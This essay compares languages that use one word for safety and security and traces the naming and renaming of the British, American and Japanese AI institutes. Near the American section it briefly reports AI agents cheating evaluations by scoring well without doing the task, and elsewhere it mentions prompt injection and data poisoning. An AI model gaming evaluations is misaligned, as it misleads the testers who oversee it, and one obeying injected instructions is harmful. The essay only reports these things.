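# Languages with one word for safety and security, and how national AI institutes are named

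## Safety and security in English, and what it means to have one word for both

English has two common nouns for protection from harm. *Safety* usually means protection from harm caused by failures, flaws or accidents. *Security* usually means protection from people who attack, break into or misuse something, and by extension the defence of a state. German, Spanish, Chinese and many other languages have one general word for both.

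The difference became a practical matter for governments when they began to set up institutes to test advanced AI models, because an institute's English name had to use one of the two words or avoid both. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That same week, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a short commentary, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which called English "one of the few languages" that separate the two ideas. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as separating them.

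### How English divides the ground

At an airport, different people handle security and safety. Screeners check luggage for weapons, while other staff keep the runway clear and the aircraft fit to fly. Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020), in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, a collection of essays on hazardous industries, note that the two groups have different training and technology, and that different regulations and contracts separate them further.

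*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the distinction in computing with the example of sending a message. Noise on the line may garble the message, and a checksum (a short number computed from the message) lets the receiver notice. But a checksum is useless against someone who intercepts the message, changes it and computes a new checksum to match. The sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to guard against that. The same distinction applies to AI systems. A self-driving car may behave well on the road but let a hacker take control remotely, and a medical system may guard its data perfectly but harm patients because of a bias in what it learned.

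Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), sets engineers' formal definitions side by side. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the international standards bodies wrote for people writing other standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security, which is narrower than security in general, as the preservation of confidentiality (only the right people can read the information), integrity (it stays accurate and complete) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). Information security may also include authenticity, accountability, reliability and non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent something.

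Neither definition mentions an attacker. Read literally, Guide 51 covers every intolerable risk whatever its cause, including sabotage, and a flood in the server room can destroy availability just as an intruder can. The distinction based on attackers comes from how engineers work. Safety engineers list hazards and estimate failure rates, while security engineers model threats, map the paths an attack might take and try to break in themselves.

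### Intent, direction and the case of misuse

According to Bieder and Pettersen Gould, academics who want a sharper distinction than the standards provide draw it in one of two ways. Many distinguish by intent, treating accidents as safety matters and deliberate acts as security matters. Others distinguish by the direction of harm, so that safety concerns harm the system does to its surroundings and security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. Zhao takes this second distinction from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two researchers on critical systems, and adds that it is not a complete definition.

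The two tests often agree, but not always. A lightning strike on a data centre is a safety matter by the first test, because nobody intended it, but a security matter by the second, because the harm runs from the surroundings to the system. The first test has another problem, because safety research also deals with intentional acts, as Jore (2017) points out in *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety*. A mechanic who skips a check to save time breaks the rule on purpose but doesn't intend any harm. Jore therefore proposes malice as the dividing line, and reserves security for dangers from deliberate and malicious acts such as terrorism, sabotage, organised crime or hacking.

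Even if safety and security were clearly distinguished, a problem in one could still affect the other. Zhao imagines a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have a remedy for every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes how readily the car's sensors register an object. The attack is a security event, but it invalidates a previously sound safety argument. Reviewers who look only for gaps in the list of hazards may never ask how the car verifies its updates.

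Misuse is the hardest kind of problem to classify as either safety or security. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help with a fraud, and the chatbot, working exactly as built, helps him. Nobody has broken into anything, and the company has lost none of the confidentiality, integrity or availability that ISO/IEC 27000 lists. This is a safety problem if we classify by the direction of harm, which runs from the system to the victims, but a security problem if we classify by intent, because the user is a criminal.

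Lin and colleagues try to settle such cases by asking what went wrong. If a flaw in the model misleads an ordinary user, for instance with bad medical advice, they classify the misuse as a safety problem. If someone exploits the system on purpose, they classify it as a security problem. Their example is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that overrides the model's instructions. A fraudster who simply asks the model for help fits neither category well. He intends harm, but their definition of AI security requires an attack on the system's "data, algorithms, or operations", and he hasn't made one. They acknowledge that misuse shows how tangled the boundary between safety and security is.

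Official documents also disagree on this point. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, as Lin and colleagues describe it, counts malicious use as part of safety and uses "security" only for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The British government put fraud and other crimes committed with AI under "security" when it renamed its institute that year. The same fraud can therefore fall under either English word, and the choice reflects the author's priorities as much as the nature of the fraud.

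Everyday English is looser still. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) studied how people use these nouns and their related adjectives by coding the words and grammar around each one. They found several senses for each noun and only partial support for the distinctions that specialists make. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) found enough variation between contexts to worry about misunderstandings in the protection of power grids and similar infrastructure. The English text of a 2009 EU directive on electricity, reproduced in the glossary CIPedia's *Security*, uses "security" as the general word, defining it to cover both the supply of electricity and "technical safety".

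### Four ways to separate the ideas

A one-word language is one whose ordinary general word covers both safety and security. Its speakers can still distinguish the two by adding a modifier to that word, using a second native word, borrowing an English word, or writing the English term in brackets after their own.

Norwegian can use one word for both safety and security, or a separate word for each. Turiba University's *Security and Risk Management Vocabulary* (2023) translates "security" as *sikkerhet* and "safety" as either *sikkerhet*, with the note *mot personlig fare* ("against personal danger"), or *trygghet*. Jøsang's *security terms*, a list of technical terms from the University of Oslo, gives only *trygghet* for safety and uses compounds of *sikkerhet* for the management and governance of security.

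Humord, a library thesaurus at the same university, complicates the evidence that Norwegian has separate words for safety and security. It lists *trygghet* under feelings, next to insecurity, and gives "security" as an alternative English label. In that sense *trygghet* is close to a feeling of being safe, which is quite different from tolerable risk in Guide 51. Humord's entry for *Public security* also treats "public safety" as a synonym, and gives *samfunnssikkerhet* and *offentlig sikkerhet* as the Norwegian terms. In Nynorsk, the less common of the two written forms of Norwegian, the same entry has *offentleg tryggleik*, which shares its root with *trygghet*. Humord translates *samfunnssikkerhet* as "public security", but the Norwegian government usually translates it as "societal safety", as in the title of the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Societal safety in a new era*, so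 the same compound can become either English word depending on the translator.

Russian *bezopasnost*, Portuguese *segurança*, Swedish *säkerhet* and Danish *sikkerhed* each cover both ideas, according to *Safety Versus Security*, a conference paper on computer security in the nuclear industry. In these languages, modifiers usually show which meaning is intended. In Russian, *informatsionnaya bezopasnost* is information security. In Portuguese, *segurança do trabalho* is safety at work and *segurança nacional* is national security.

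Modifiers fail when a speaker wants to contrast the two bare ideas. The same conference paper describes a presentation that its authors wrote in English for a Spanish-speaking audience. Spanish also has a single word, *seguridad*, and someone noticed only at a rehearsal that the contrast had disappeared in translation. Without extra qualifiers, the talk might have lost its whole purpose, but they fixed the problem before the presentation. This is the terminology literature's most concrete example of the problems a one-word language can cause.

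Loanwords and English terms in brackets avoid that problem, but they require the audience to know some English. Japanese has borrowed "safety" as *sēfuti*, which appears in the name of Japan's AI institute. Zhao, who proposes a separate Chinese word for security, also advises Chinese engineers to add the English term in brackets at first use.

### Is English unusual?

The Center for AI Policy gave one example for its claim, the Chinese word *anquan*. Other writers make similar claims but differ on how common the pattern is. According to CIPedia, "some languages" have a single term. Bieder and Pettersen Gould say "many" do, and Spiekermann, in a book chapter on safety, security and privacy, says "most" do, giving German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish as examples. None of them reports a count. The examples come mostly from western Europe, so they are weak evidence for a claim about languages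 in general.

Comparing two fixed phrases gives a rough check of whether a language has one word for both. GEMET, a European thesaurus of environmental terms, translates "safety standard" into several dozen languages, and the United Nations Security Council has a settled name in all of them. In nine of the eleven languages that come before English in GEMET's alphabetical list, both phrases use the same word or an adjective from it. These are Danish (*sikkerhedsnormer* and *Sikkerhedsrådet*), Dutch (*veiligheidsnorm* and *Veiligheidsraad*), Armenian, Azerbaijani, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, Croatian and Czech. The exceptions are Bulgarian, which has *bezopasnost* for the standard and *sigurnost* for the Council, and Arabic, which has *amān* and *amn*, two nouns from one root. Eleven languages are a small sample, and a language that uses one word in both phrases may still have a second word elsewhere,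 as Norwegian does.

The claim that few languages have separate words for safety and security is about right for the ordinary general words, at least in Europe, though "few" is a guess. Bulgarian and Arabic, like English, have two words in these phrases, and French has *sûreté* as well as *sécurité*, although the French pair does not match the English one exactly. The claim is wrong if it means that speakers of languages with one word cannot express the difference.

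Saying that a language has "one word for both" can mislead, because it suggests that the word means English *safety* and English *security* added together. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a chapter by linguists, tested the English, German and Chinese words by paraphrasing each into simple vocabulary that translates easily and checking against collections of real texts. It found larger differences than many people would expect, and connects them with culture. It also distinguishes two senses of the Chinese word. A general word can therefore have more than one meaning, and can differ in meaning from the general word in another language.

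### Does a missing word hide a concept?

An English speaker who contributed to the German collection *Security Culture* admits suspecting that Germans must hear something different in *Sicherheit*, their only word for both safety and security. The idea that vocabulary shapes thought has long been associated with the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. Researchers have tested it mainly on colour words, because they can measure colour precisely in a laboratory.

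Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) recruited 26 native speakers of Russian and 24 of English in the Boston area and analysed data from 21 in each group. Participants saw three squares at once, drawn from a scale of twenty blues, and pressed a key to show which of the bottom two matched the one on top. The square that didn't match was sometimes in the same Russian category as the other two and sometimes in the other category.

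When the colours were close together, Russian speakers were on average 124 milliseconds faster if the border ran between them (1,164 against 1,288). English speakers showed no reliable difference (900 against 914). The Russian advantage disappeared when participants silently rehearsed an eight-digit number during the task, but remained when they remembered a pattern of squares instead. Winawer and colleagues concluded that people were using words as they looked at the colours. When the colours were further apart, the border made no difference for either group.

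Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, did not replicate this famous result. They repeated the task with more trials for each pair of colours and found no gain in speed at the border between the two Russian blues, although the same method did show a gain at the border between light blue and green. They suspect that the original effect came from dark blues, which are harder to tell apart on a light background and may have slowed the Russian group, already the slower of the two. Their study also has weaknesses, because they could reproduce only fifteen of the twenty blues and nearly all their Russian speakers had grown up with a second language in the Baltic states.

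Evidence from brain recordings has since shifted in the same direction. An earlier study of Greek speakers, who also have two basic words for blue, found an enlarged early brain response when the shade of blue changed. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, ran a close copy of that experiment with Russian speakers and did not find the enlarged response. The early responses followed contrast and lightness instead. Some researchers still work from the older view. In the simulation *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, an artificial network with Russian-style labels developed slightly more neurons specific to single shades of blue, 29.1 on average against 26.4 without labels. Such a simulation can show how this effect might arise in people, but it can't show that the effect occurs.

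Even if the 2007 result is entirely correct, it concerns a difference of a tenth of a second in a hard visual task, and the difference disappears when participants are also remembering digits. A ministry drafting the mandate of an AI institute has months and can write a definition. Another finding from the study gets less attention but is more useful here. When Winawer and colleagues asked English speakers, who have one basic word for blue, to divide the twenty blues into light and dark, they put the border in almost exactly the same place as the Russian speakers did.

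Zhao makes a more modest and better argument. He writes that Chinese researchers know safety and security differ, but they lack an easy and lasting way to record the difference. Each author must explain it again, and it never becomes a standard part of keywords, course titles, database fields or reviewers' checklists. This claim about paperwork is plausible, and somebody could test it, for example by comparing risk registers in two languages. Zhao supports it with argument and invented cases but does not count actual errors.

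Many Norwegian petroleum companies run programmes in "security culture", a counterpart to the older "safety culture", so sharing one general word, *sikkerhet*, did not stop them from treating safety and security as separate jobs. Bieder and Pettersen Gould, who report this from a chapter by Jore, complain that security culture has little analysis behind it and that the line between safety and security blurs in use. The line also blurs in an English-language electricity directive, so *sikkerhet* is unlikely to be the only cause.

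## Britain and the United States: what the English renamings changed

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute and later dropped "safety" from its name. Britain replaced it with "security" in February 2025. In June 2025 the American institute became a centre for "standards and innovation", and in the autumn of 2026 it replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence". Neither of the later American names includes "security". The two governments gave different reasons for dropping "safety".

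### The British announcement

Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of defence and foreign policy officials, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris ended. In his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth and better public services from AI, but said none of this would be possible unless Britain could mitigate the risks.

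In a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government explained that the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these involve somebody who means harm, so the new name fits them well, though the government presumably picked them with the name in mind.

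The government also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias in a model is usually a safety problem, but freedom of speech is harder to classify. The government did not say what work on speech it had in mind, or whether the institute had ever done any.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes that threaten British citizens. The team would study, among other subjects, how AI is used to make images of child sexual abuse and how to prevent it. This research was meant to support the government's plans, announced earlier that month, to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images. The institute would also assess the risks of the most advanced models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and draw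 on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

The government also had economic aims. It argued that a "revitalised" institute would raise public confidence in AI, which would lead people and businesses to adopt it faster and so bring growth. The same press release announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services.

The institute remained AISI because "safety" and "security" begin with the same letter, and its official page still used the acronym in 2026. This was convenient for the institute, but a reader who sees "AISI" in a document has to check the date to know which word the S stands for.

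### Did the British institute's work change?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". Many readers would naturally suspect that the new name meant a change in the work, and both men had an interest in dispelling that suspicion.

The government's account of the change shifted slightly within ten days, from a new beginning to a continuation. In its press release of 14 February, the government said that protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI, starting "from today". On 24 February, Kyle (2025) told the House of Commons in a written statement that national security, alongside protection from crime, "will continue to be a driving principle" of that approach, and that the new name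 better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". The difference may only reflect a press officer's need for news and a minister's wish to reassure Parliament, but it makes the official wording poor evidence for either view.

On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. He repeated the press release's explanation almost word for word, including its examples of weapons, cyberattacks and crimes.

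The case that the institute's work became narrower starts from the meaning of the old name. According to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, "safety" had a slightly wider scope than "security", covering misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI models on society as well as cyberattacks. On this reading, an institute for security would concentrate on the more immediate threats and drop the others.

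"Pivot to cybersecurity" is an exaggeration. Cyberattacks were one item in a list that also included biological weapons and fraud, and the government added a team to study crime. The broader claim that the institute's scope narrowed has better support, because the government itself ruled out a focus on bias. After February 2025, an applicant who wanted to study whether a model treats job candidates unfairly would have had reason to look elsewhere.

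The institute's work could have stayed the same after the government excluded bias if the institute was already doing little on the subject. In that case, the sentence about bias showed critics what the institute was not, and changed nothing for the researchers. If some of the staff were working on bias, Kyle's assurance was wrong for them at least. The government published no breakdown of staff or spending by subject with the announcement, so an outsider could not tell which was true.

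The evidence from teams weakly favours continuity. The government announced a new team but did not announce closing an old one. A new team can still draw money and attention away from others, especially in a small organisation, and the government would be unlikely to admit this in a press release.

By 2026 the institute's official description was broader than the announcement of its new name. The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". It does research, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. Apart from the institute's name, the description uses neither "safety" nor "security", and it does not limit the institute's work to threats from criminals or hostile states. The mission would cover a study of a model that fails without any attacker just as it would cover a study of one that helps to make a weapon.

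That sentence is too general to show how the researchers divide their time, but it does suggest that the government did not write the narrowest reading of "security" into the institute's purpose. The clearest changes are therefore the two that the government itself announced: less room for work on bias and more work on crime. Comparing what the institute published on each subject before and after February 2025 would provide much better evidence than the minister's assurance or the headlines.

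The institute has also moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In 2025 it answered to Kyle as Technology Secretary. Because the institute advises governments, this move may matter more than its new name.

### The American institute becomes a centre for standards

The American institute, founded under President Joe Biden, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that Lutnick would reform the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The statement's full title calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

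Kyle had presented national security as the purpose of the British institute. Lutnick, by contrast, complained that people had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He was evidently objecting to what others had done in the name of national security and not to the aim itself, since he said in the next sentence that the centre would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

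The rest of the statement supports this. The American government left "security" out of the institute's new name but used the word throughout the mandate. "Security" appears seven times in the statement, counting the Department of Homeland Security, and "cybersecurity" and "biosecurity" appear as well. "Safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

The US Department of Commerce gave the centre six tasks:

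- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to get into a system or control it;
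- work out methods of evaluation with other parts of government, including the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

The second task directs the centre to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", all of which were also among Kyle's examples for the British institute. So the two bodies had much the same dangerous capabilities to test for, despite their quite different names. The rest of their work differs more. The American mandate does not mention fraud or child sexual abuse, and the British announcement gave the institute no part in trade disputes or in a contest over standards.

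American commentators divided over the renaming much as British ones had. Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School that the "one-letter shift" from AISI to CAISI was deliberate and marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a more favourable response, which welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" as a sign of support from both parties, industry and the public. The group wanted the institute to survive, so it had some reason to describe the change that way.

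According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the renamed centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating the safety and vulnerabilities of systems. Its place in government did not change at first. NIST (2025) confirmed in slides for an advisory committee that month that the centre would stay inside the agency and keep working with its other AI programmes.

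The six tasks give some support to both camps, since they include testing dangerous capabilities and fighting foreign regulation. A presentation from the following spring better supports Carvao's view. In it, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Two of these concern adoption. The last concerns harm that outsiders might do to American systems, which is security in the narrowest sense. None plainly describes protecting the public from an AI system that goes wrong by itself.

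However, a list on a slide doesn't cover everything an organisation does. The centre has published an article on its research blog about AI agents that cheat in evaluations by getting a good score without doing the task as the testers intended. This is a safety problem because no attacker is involved, and the centre studied it even though the word "safety" is not in its name or mandate.

### "Super Intelligence"

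The second American change concerned the term "Artificial Intelligence" and had little to do with safety or security. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), whose purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), was to replace that term. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order directs federal departments to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The stated reason is that the old term no longer adequately describes what the technology can do.

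AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The order instead defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A program that forecasts electricity demand would qualify. A foreign official who knows only the industry's meaning could easily assume that an agency with "Super Intelligence" in its name studies machines more intelligent than any human.

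NIST last modified its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The exact date of the change is uncertain because the Commerce Department does not seem to have issued a statement about it, as it did for the June 2025 renaming. The new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

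Swapping two words directly would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the new name puts innovation before standards. Its acronym, CAISSI, differs from the old one by a single letter and still contains "AI", which now stands for "Advancing Innovation".

The mandate hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the statement of June 2025, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other substantive difference is that two references to working with the agency's Information Technology Laboratory now mention "NIST staff" instead. Further down the page, the heading of a news item still uses "CAISI" for an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Giella found the same mixture of "SI" and "AI" on pages of the State and Energy departments.

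The centre had serious troubles in 2026, but each began weeks or months before the executive order, while it was still called CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing.

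Funding also limits the centre, regardless of its name. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI and others asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Control of the centre was shifting too. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy there, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the move might lead the government to alter or mute findings the technology industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more funding.

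## Japan: anzen, anzen hoshō and an institute named with English loanwords

Japan founded its AI institute in February 2024, three months after Britain, and has never changed its name. The institute is known abroad as the Japan AI Safety Institute, or J-AISI, and in Japan as *AI Sēfuti Insutityūto* (AIセーフティ・インスティテュート), which is "AI Safety Institute" as a Japanese speaker pronounces it. Officials routinely use *anzen*, the ordinary Japanese word for safety, to describe the institute's work, but they left it out of the name.

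### The words

| Word | Script | Literal sense or origin | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *anzen* | 安全 | calm and whole | safety |
| *anzen hoshō* | 安全保障 | guarantee of safety | national security |
| *hoan* | 保安 | keeping order and safety | safety or security, depending on the compound |
| *anshin* | 安心 | calm heart | peace of mind |
| *sēfuti* | セーフティ | English "safety" | safety, mostly as a technical term |
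| *sekyuriti* | セキュリティ | English "security" | security of computers, data and buildings |

*Anzen* is the general word, and it appears in both fixed phrases used for the rough test. A safety standard is *anzen kijun* and the UN Security Council is *Anzen Hoshō Rijikai*, so Japanese counts as a one-word language. But the Council's name also contains *hoshō*, a guarantee, and *anzen hoshō* is the normal term for the defence of a state. It makes a Japanese reader think of treaties and armies. J-AISI uses the term this way in its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), where it says that the scope of AI safety in the United States has grown to include *anzen hoshō*. The English edition, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), has "national security" at that point.

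*Anzen* can also refer to the state without *hoshō* added. In *AISIの活動紹介* (2026) ("Introducing AISI's Activities"), Akiko Murakami, the institute's director, lists among its aims deterring events that threaten *kokka no anzen*, literally "the safety of the state". Her example is harm to people's lives and property as AI spreads, which could come from an attack or an accident. An English translator would have to choose between "national safety", which sounds odd, and "national security", which sounds like a matter for the defence ministry.

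*Hoan*, a word J-AISI does not use, also covers both ideas, but mainly in fixed compounds. The airport security check is *hoan kensa*, and the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, which is about leaks and explosions, also has *hoan* in its Japanese title. The coast guard is *Kaijō Hoan-chō*. Its English name changed from Maritime Safety Agency to Japan Coast Guard in 2000, but its Japanese name stayed the same.

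*Anshin* describes how people feel. In a 2025 presentation, *AIのリスクと安全性* ("AI Risks and Safety"), Murakami compares it with *anzen*. She defines *anzen* as the absence of intolerable risk, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, which English-speaking engineers also use. She defines *anshin*, following the general dictionary *Kōjien*, as having no worries and a mind at rest, and adds that it is largely subjective. She concludes that people need both technical means of using AI safely and information that lets them use it without worrying.

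English loanwords cover most of the meanings that *anzen* and *anzen hoshō* don't. *Sekyuriti* (security) is an everyday word, and information security is *jōhō sekyuriti*. *Sēfuti* (safety) is less common outside compounds such as *sēfuti netto*, a safety net.

### How far Japanese lacks the distinction

Japanese specialists distinguish safety from security without much trouble. The government's AI Guidelines for Business, which Murakami summarises in the same presentation, contain ten principles. The second is *anzensei*, the property of being safe, which covers reliability, robustness, people's ability to control a system and the quality of its training data, among other things. The fifth is *sekyuriti kakuho*, ensuring security, which covers unauthorised manipulation and tampering with data.

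Her slide lists safety as a principle of its own, but in one place, three lines later, it also puts safety under security, in the list "confidentiality, integrity and *anzensei*". The usual third item is availability. *Anzensei* (安全性) is probably a mistake, because it differs from the word for integrity, *kanzensei* (完全性), by one character.

Akira Otsuka distinguished the two words more clearly in May 2026, when he presented the security part of a Japanese project on testing AI models. On his slide, he defined *sēfuti* as preventing an AI system from harming its surroundings, as when a self-driving car avoids a collision. The threats to safety are accidents, unintended flaws and changes in the data the system receives. *Sekyuriti* means protecting the system itself from outsiders, such as people who poison its training data or extract a copy of the model. Otsuka wants testers to be clear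 about which of the two they are testing.

He combines the two English tests, intent and direction of harm, and so has the same problem with cases where the tests give different answers. His slide draws on an English-language paper, and he writes both terms as loanwords with the English in brackets. An engineer who reads the slide learns the English distinction more or less intact, but only through English terms.

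Misuse is as hard to classify in Japanese as in English. Murakami divides the risks of AI into technical and social ones, and describes a criminal case under each. The social case is that of a 25-year-old man whom police arrested in May 2024 on suspicion of using several chatbots to help him make ransomware, a program that locks up data for money. The technical case is that of three teenagers arrested in February 2025 and accused of using AI to write a program that logged in to a mobile phone company with other people's passwords and took out contracts. Perhaps she separated the cases because the teenagers broke into a real system, while nobody had found any damage from the ransomware, but she doesn't explain. In both cases somebody with criminal aims got an AI system to write harmful code.

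Japanese has no native general noun for protection against attackers that excludes accidents, but it can still express the distinction. In one respect it is more precise than English, which uses "security" for both passwords and armies. Japanese normally uses *sekyuriti* for passwords and *anzen hoshō* for armies, so Japanese speakers who hear that a government has given its AI institute a security mandate can usually tell which kind is meant.

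### The institute and its name

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute at a meeting of the government's AI Strategy Council on 21 December 2023, a few weeks after Britain held the first AI Safety Summit. It opened on 14 February 2024, according to J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024) ("About the AI Safety Institute"). Its secretariat is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part in its work. They include the police, the defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat, whose Japanese name contains *anzen hoshō*.

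Murakami's opening slides at an event in May 2026 give the institute's two official names, the loanword name in Japanese and "Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)" in English. Only the English name includes the country. The Japanese abbreviation is AISI, which staff pronounce *eishī*.

Neither J-AISI's annual report nor its general overview explains why the government used loanwords. The Cabinet Office (2024) comes closest, writing in March 2024 that Japan had founded the institute "as in" the United States and Britain because of growing international concern about *AI no anzensei*, the safety of AI. It used the native word for the subject and the loanword for the institute in the same sentence, so it evidently did not find *anzen* unsuitable for AI.

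The most likely explanation is that the government copied a name that already existed, though this is an inference. In J-AISI's account of its origins, as Kanehiro Akinai summarises it in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026) ("AI Safety Bodies of Japan and Korea Hold First Joint Technical Meeting"), *AI Sēfuti Insutityūto* refers first to the British and American institutes and then to the Japanese one. The British summit is likewise called *AI Sēfuti Samitto*. The loanwords were already a label for a type of organisation by the time Kishida spoke.

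The use of a loanword for "institute" supports the same conclusion. Japanese has a common word for a research institute, *kenkyūjo*, and three of J-AISI's five partners have it in their names, including RIKEN (*Rikagaku Kenkyūjo*) and the National Institute of Informatics (*Kokuritsu Jōhōgaku Kenkyūjo*). If officials had only worried that *anzen* was too broad, they could have combined *sēfuti* with *kenkyūjo*, but they borrowed the English word "institute" as well.

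A second possibility is that the people who named the institute wanted to avoid an association with *anzen hoshō*, since *anzen* in the name might have made readers think of national security. This is plausible, but nothing in J-AISI's own documents supports it, and the National Security Secretariat was among the participants anyway.

The loanword *sēfuti*, unlike *anzen*, doesn't cover security. If the institute's Japanese name used *anzen*, the government could follow Britain by changing "Safety" to "Security" only in English, much as the coast guard changed only its English name in 2000. But anyone who knew the two English words would see a contradiction between "Japan AI Security Institute" and *AI Sēfuti Insutityūto*, so the government would have to change both names or neither.

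Loanwords also lack a settled spelling. The official form is セーフティ, with a short final vowel. The title slide of Murakami's July 2025 talk *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* ("AI Safety Developments Around the World and the AI Safety Institute") has a long one, セーフティー, and drops the dot between the words, but the talk uses the official form a few slides later. The conference page for Tsukiji, Kashiwada and colleagues' *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (2025), a paper on joint testing, gives the official name in the authors' affiliations, but its list of organisers has the long vowel and a different spelling of "institute", インスティチュート. These differences are a bigger problem for databases than for people, because a search for the exact official name would miss the director's own title slide.

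Journalists can avoid the problem by translating the loanwords back into Japanese. Akinai's headline refers to the Japanese and Korean institutes together as *AI anzen kikan* ("AI safety bodies"), using the native word for safety, and gives the loanword name only in the body of the article.

### A "safety" that includes security

J-AISI defines AI *sēfuti* in its annual report as a state in which people have preserved five things, on the basis of a human-centred approach:

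- *anzensei* (safety) and fairness, to reduce the social risks of using AI, including physical, psychological and economic ones;
- protection of privacy, to prevent improper use of personal data;
- *sekyuriti kakuho* (ensuring security), to deal with weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside;
- transparency, so that people can verify a system and get suitable information about it.

The third item on the list is security in the ordinary English sense, which includes protection against attackers. This definition makes security one part of safety, so an institute that changed its name from "safety" to "security" would be naming itself after only that part.

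The Japanese definition uses *sēfuti* for the whole concept and *anzensei* for one of its components. In English both become "safety", so J-AISI's English edition defines "AI Safety" as a state in which, among other things, "safety and fairness are maintained". A reader could fairly call that circular, but the Japanese original isn't, because borrowing the English word gave Japanese a second term.

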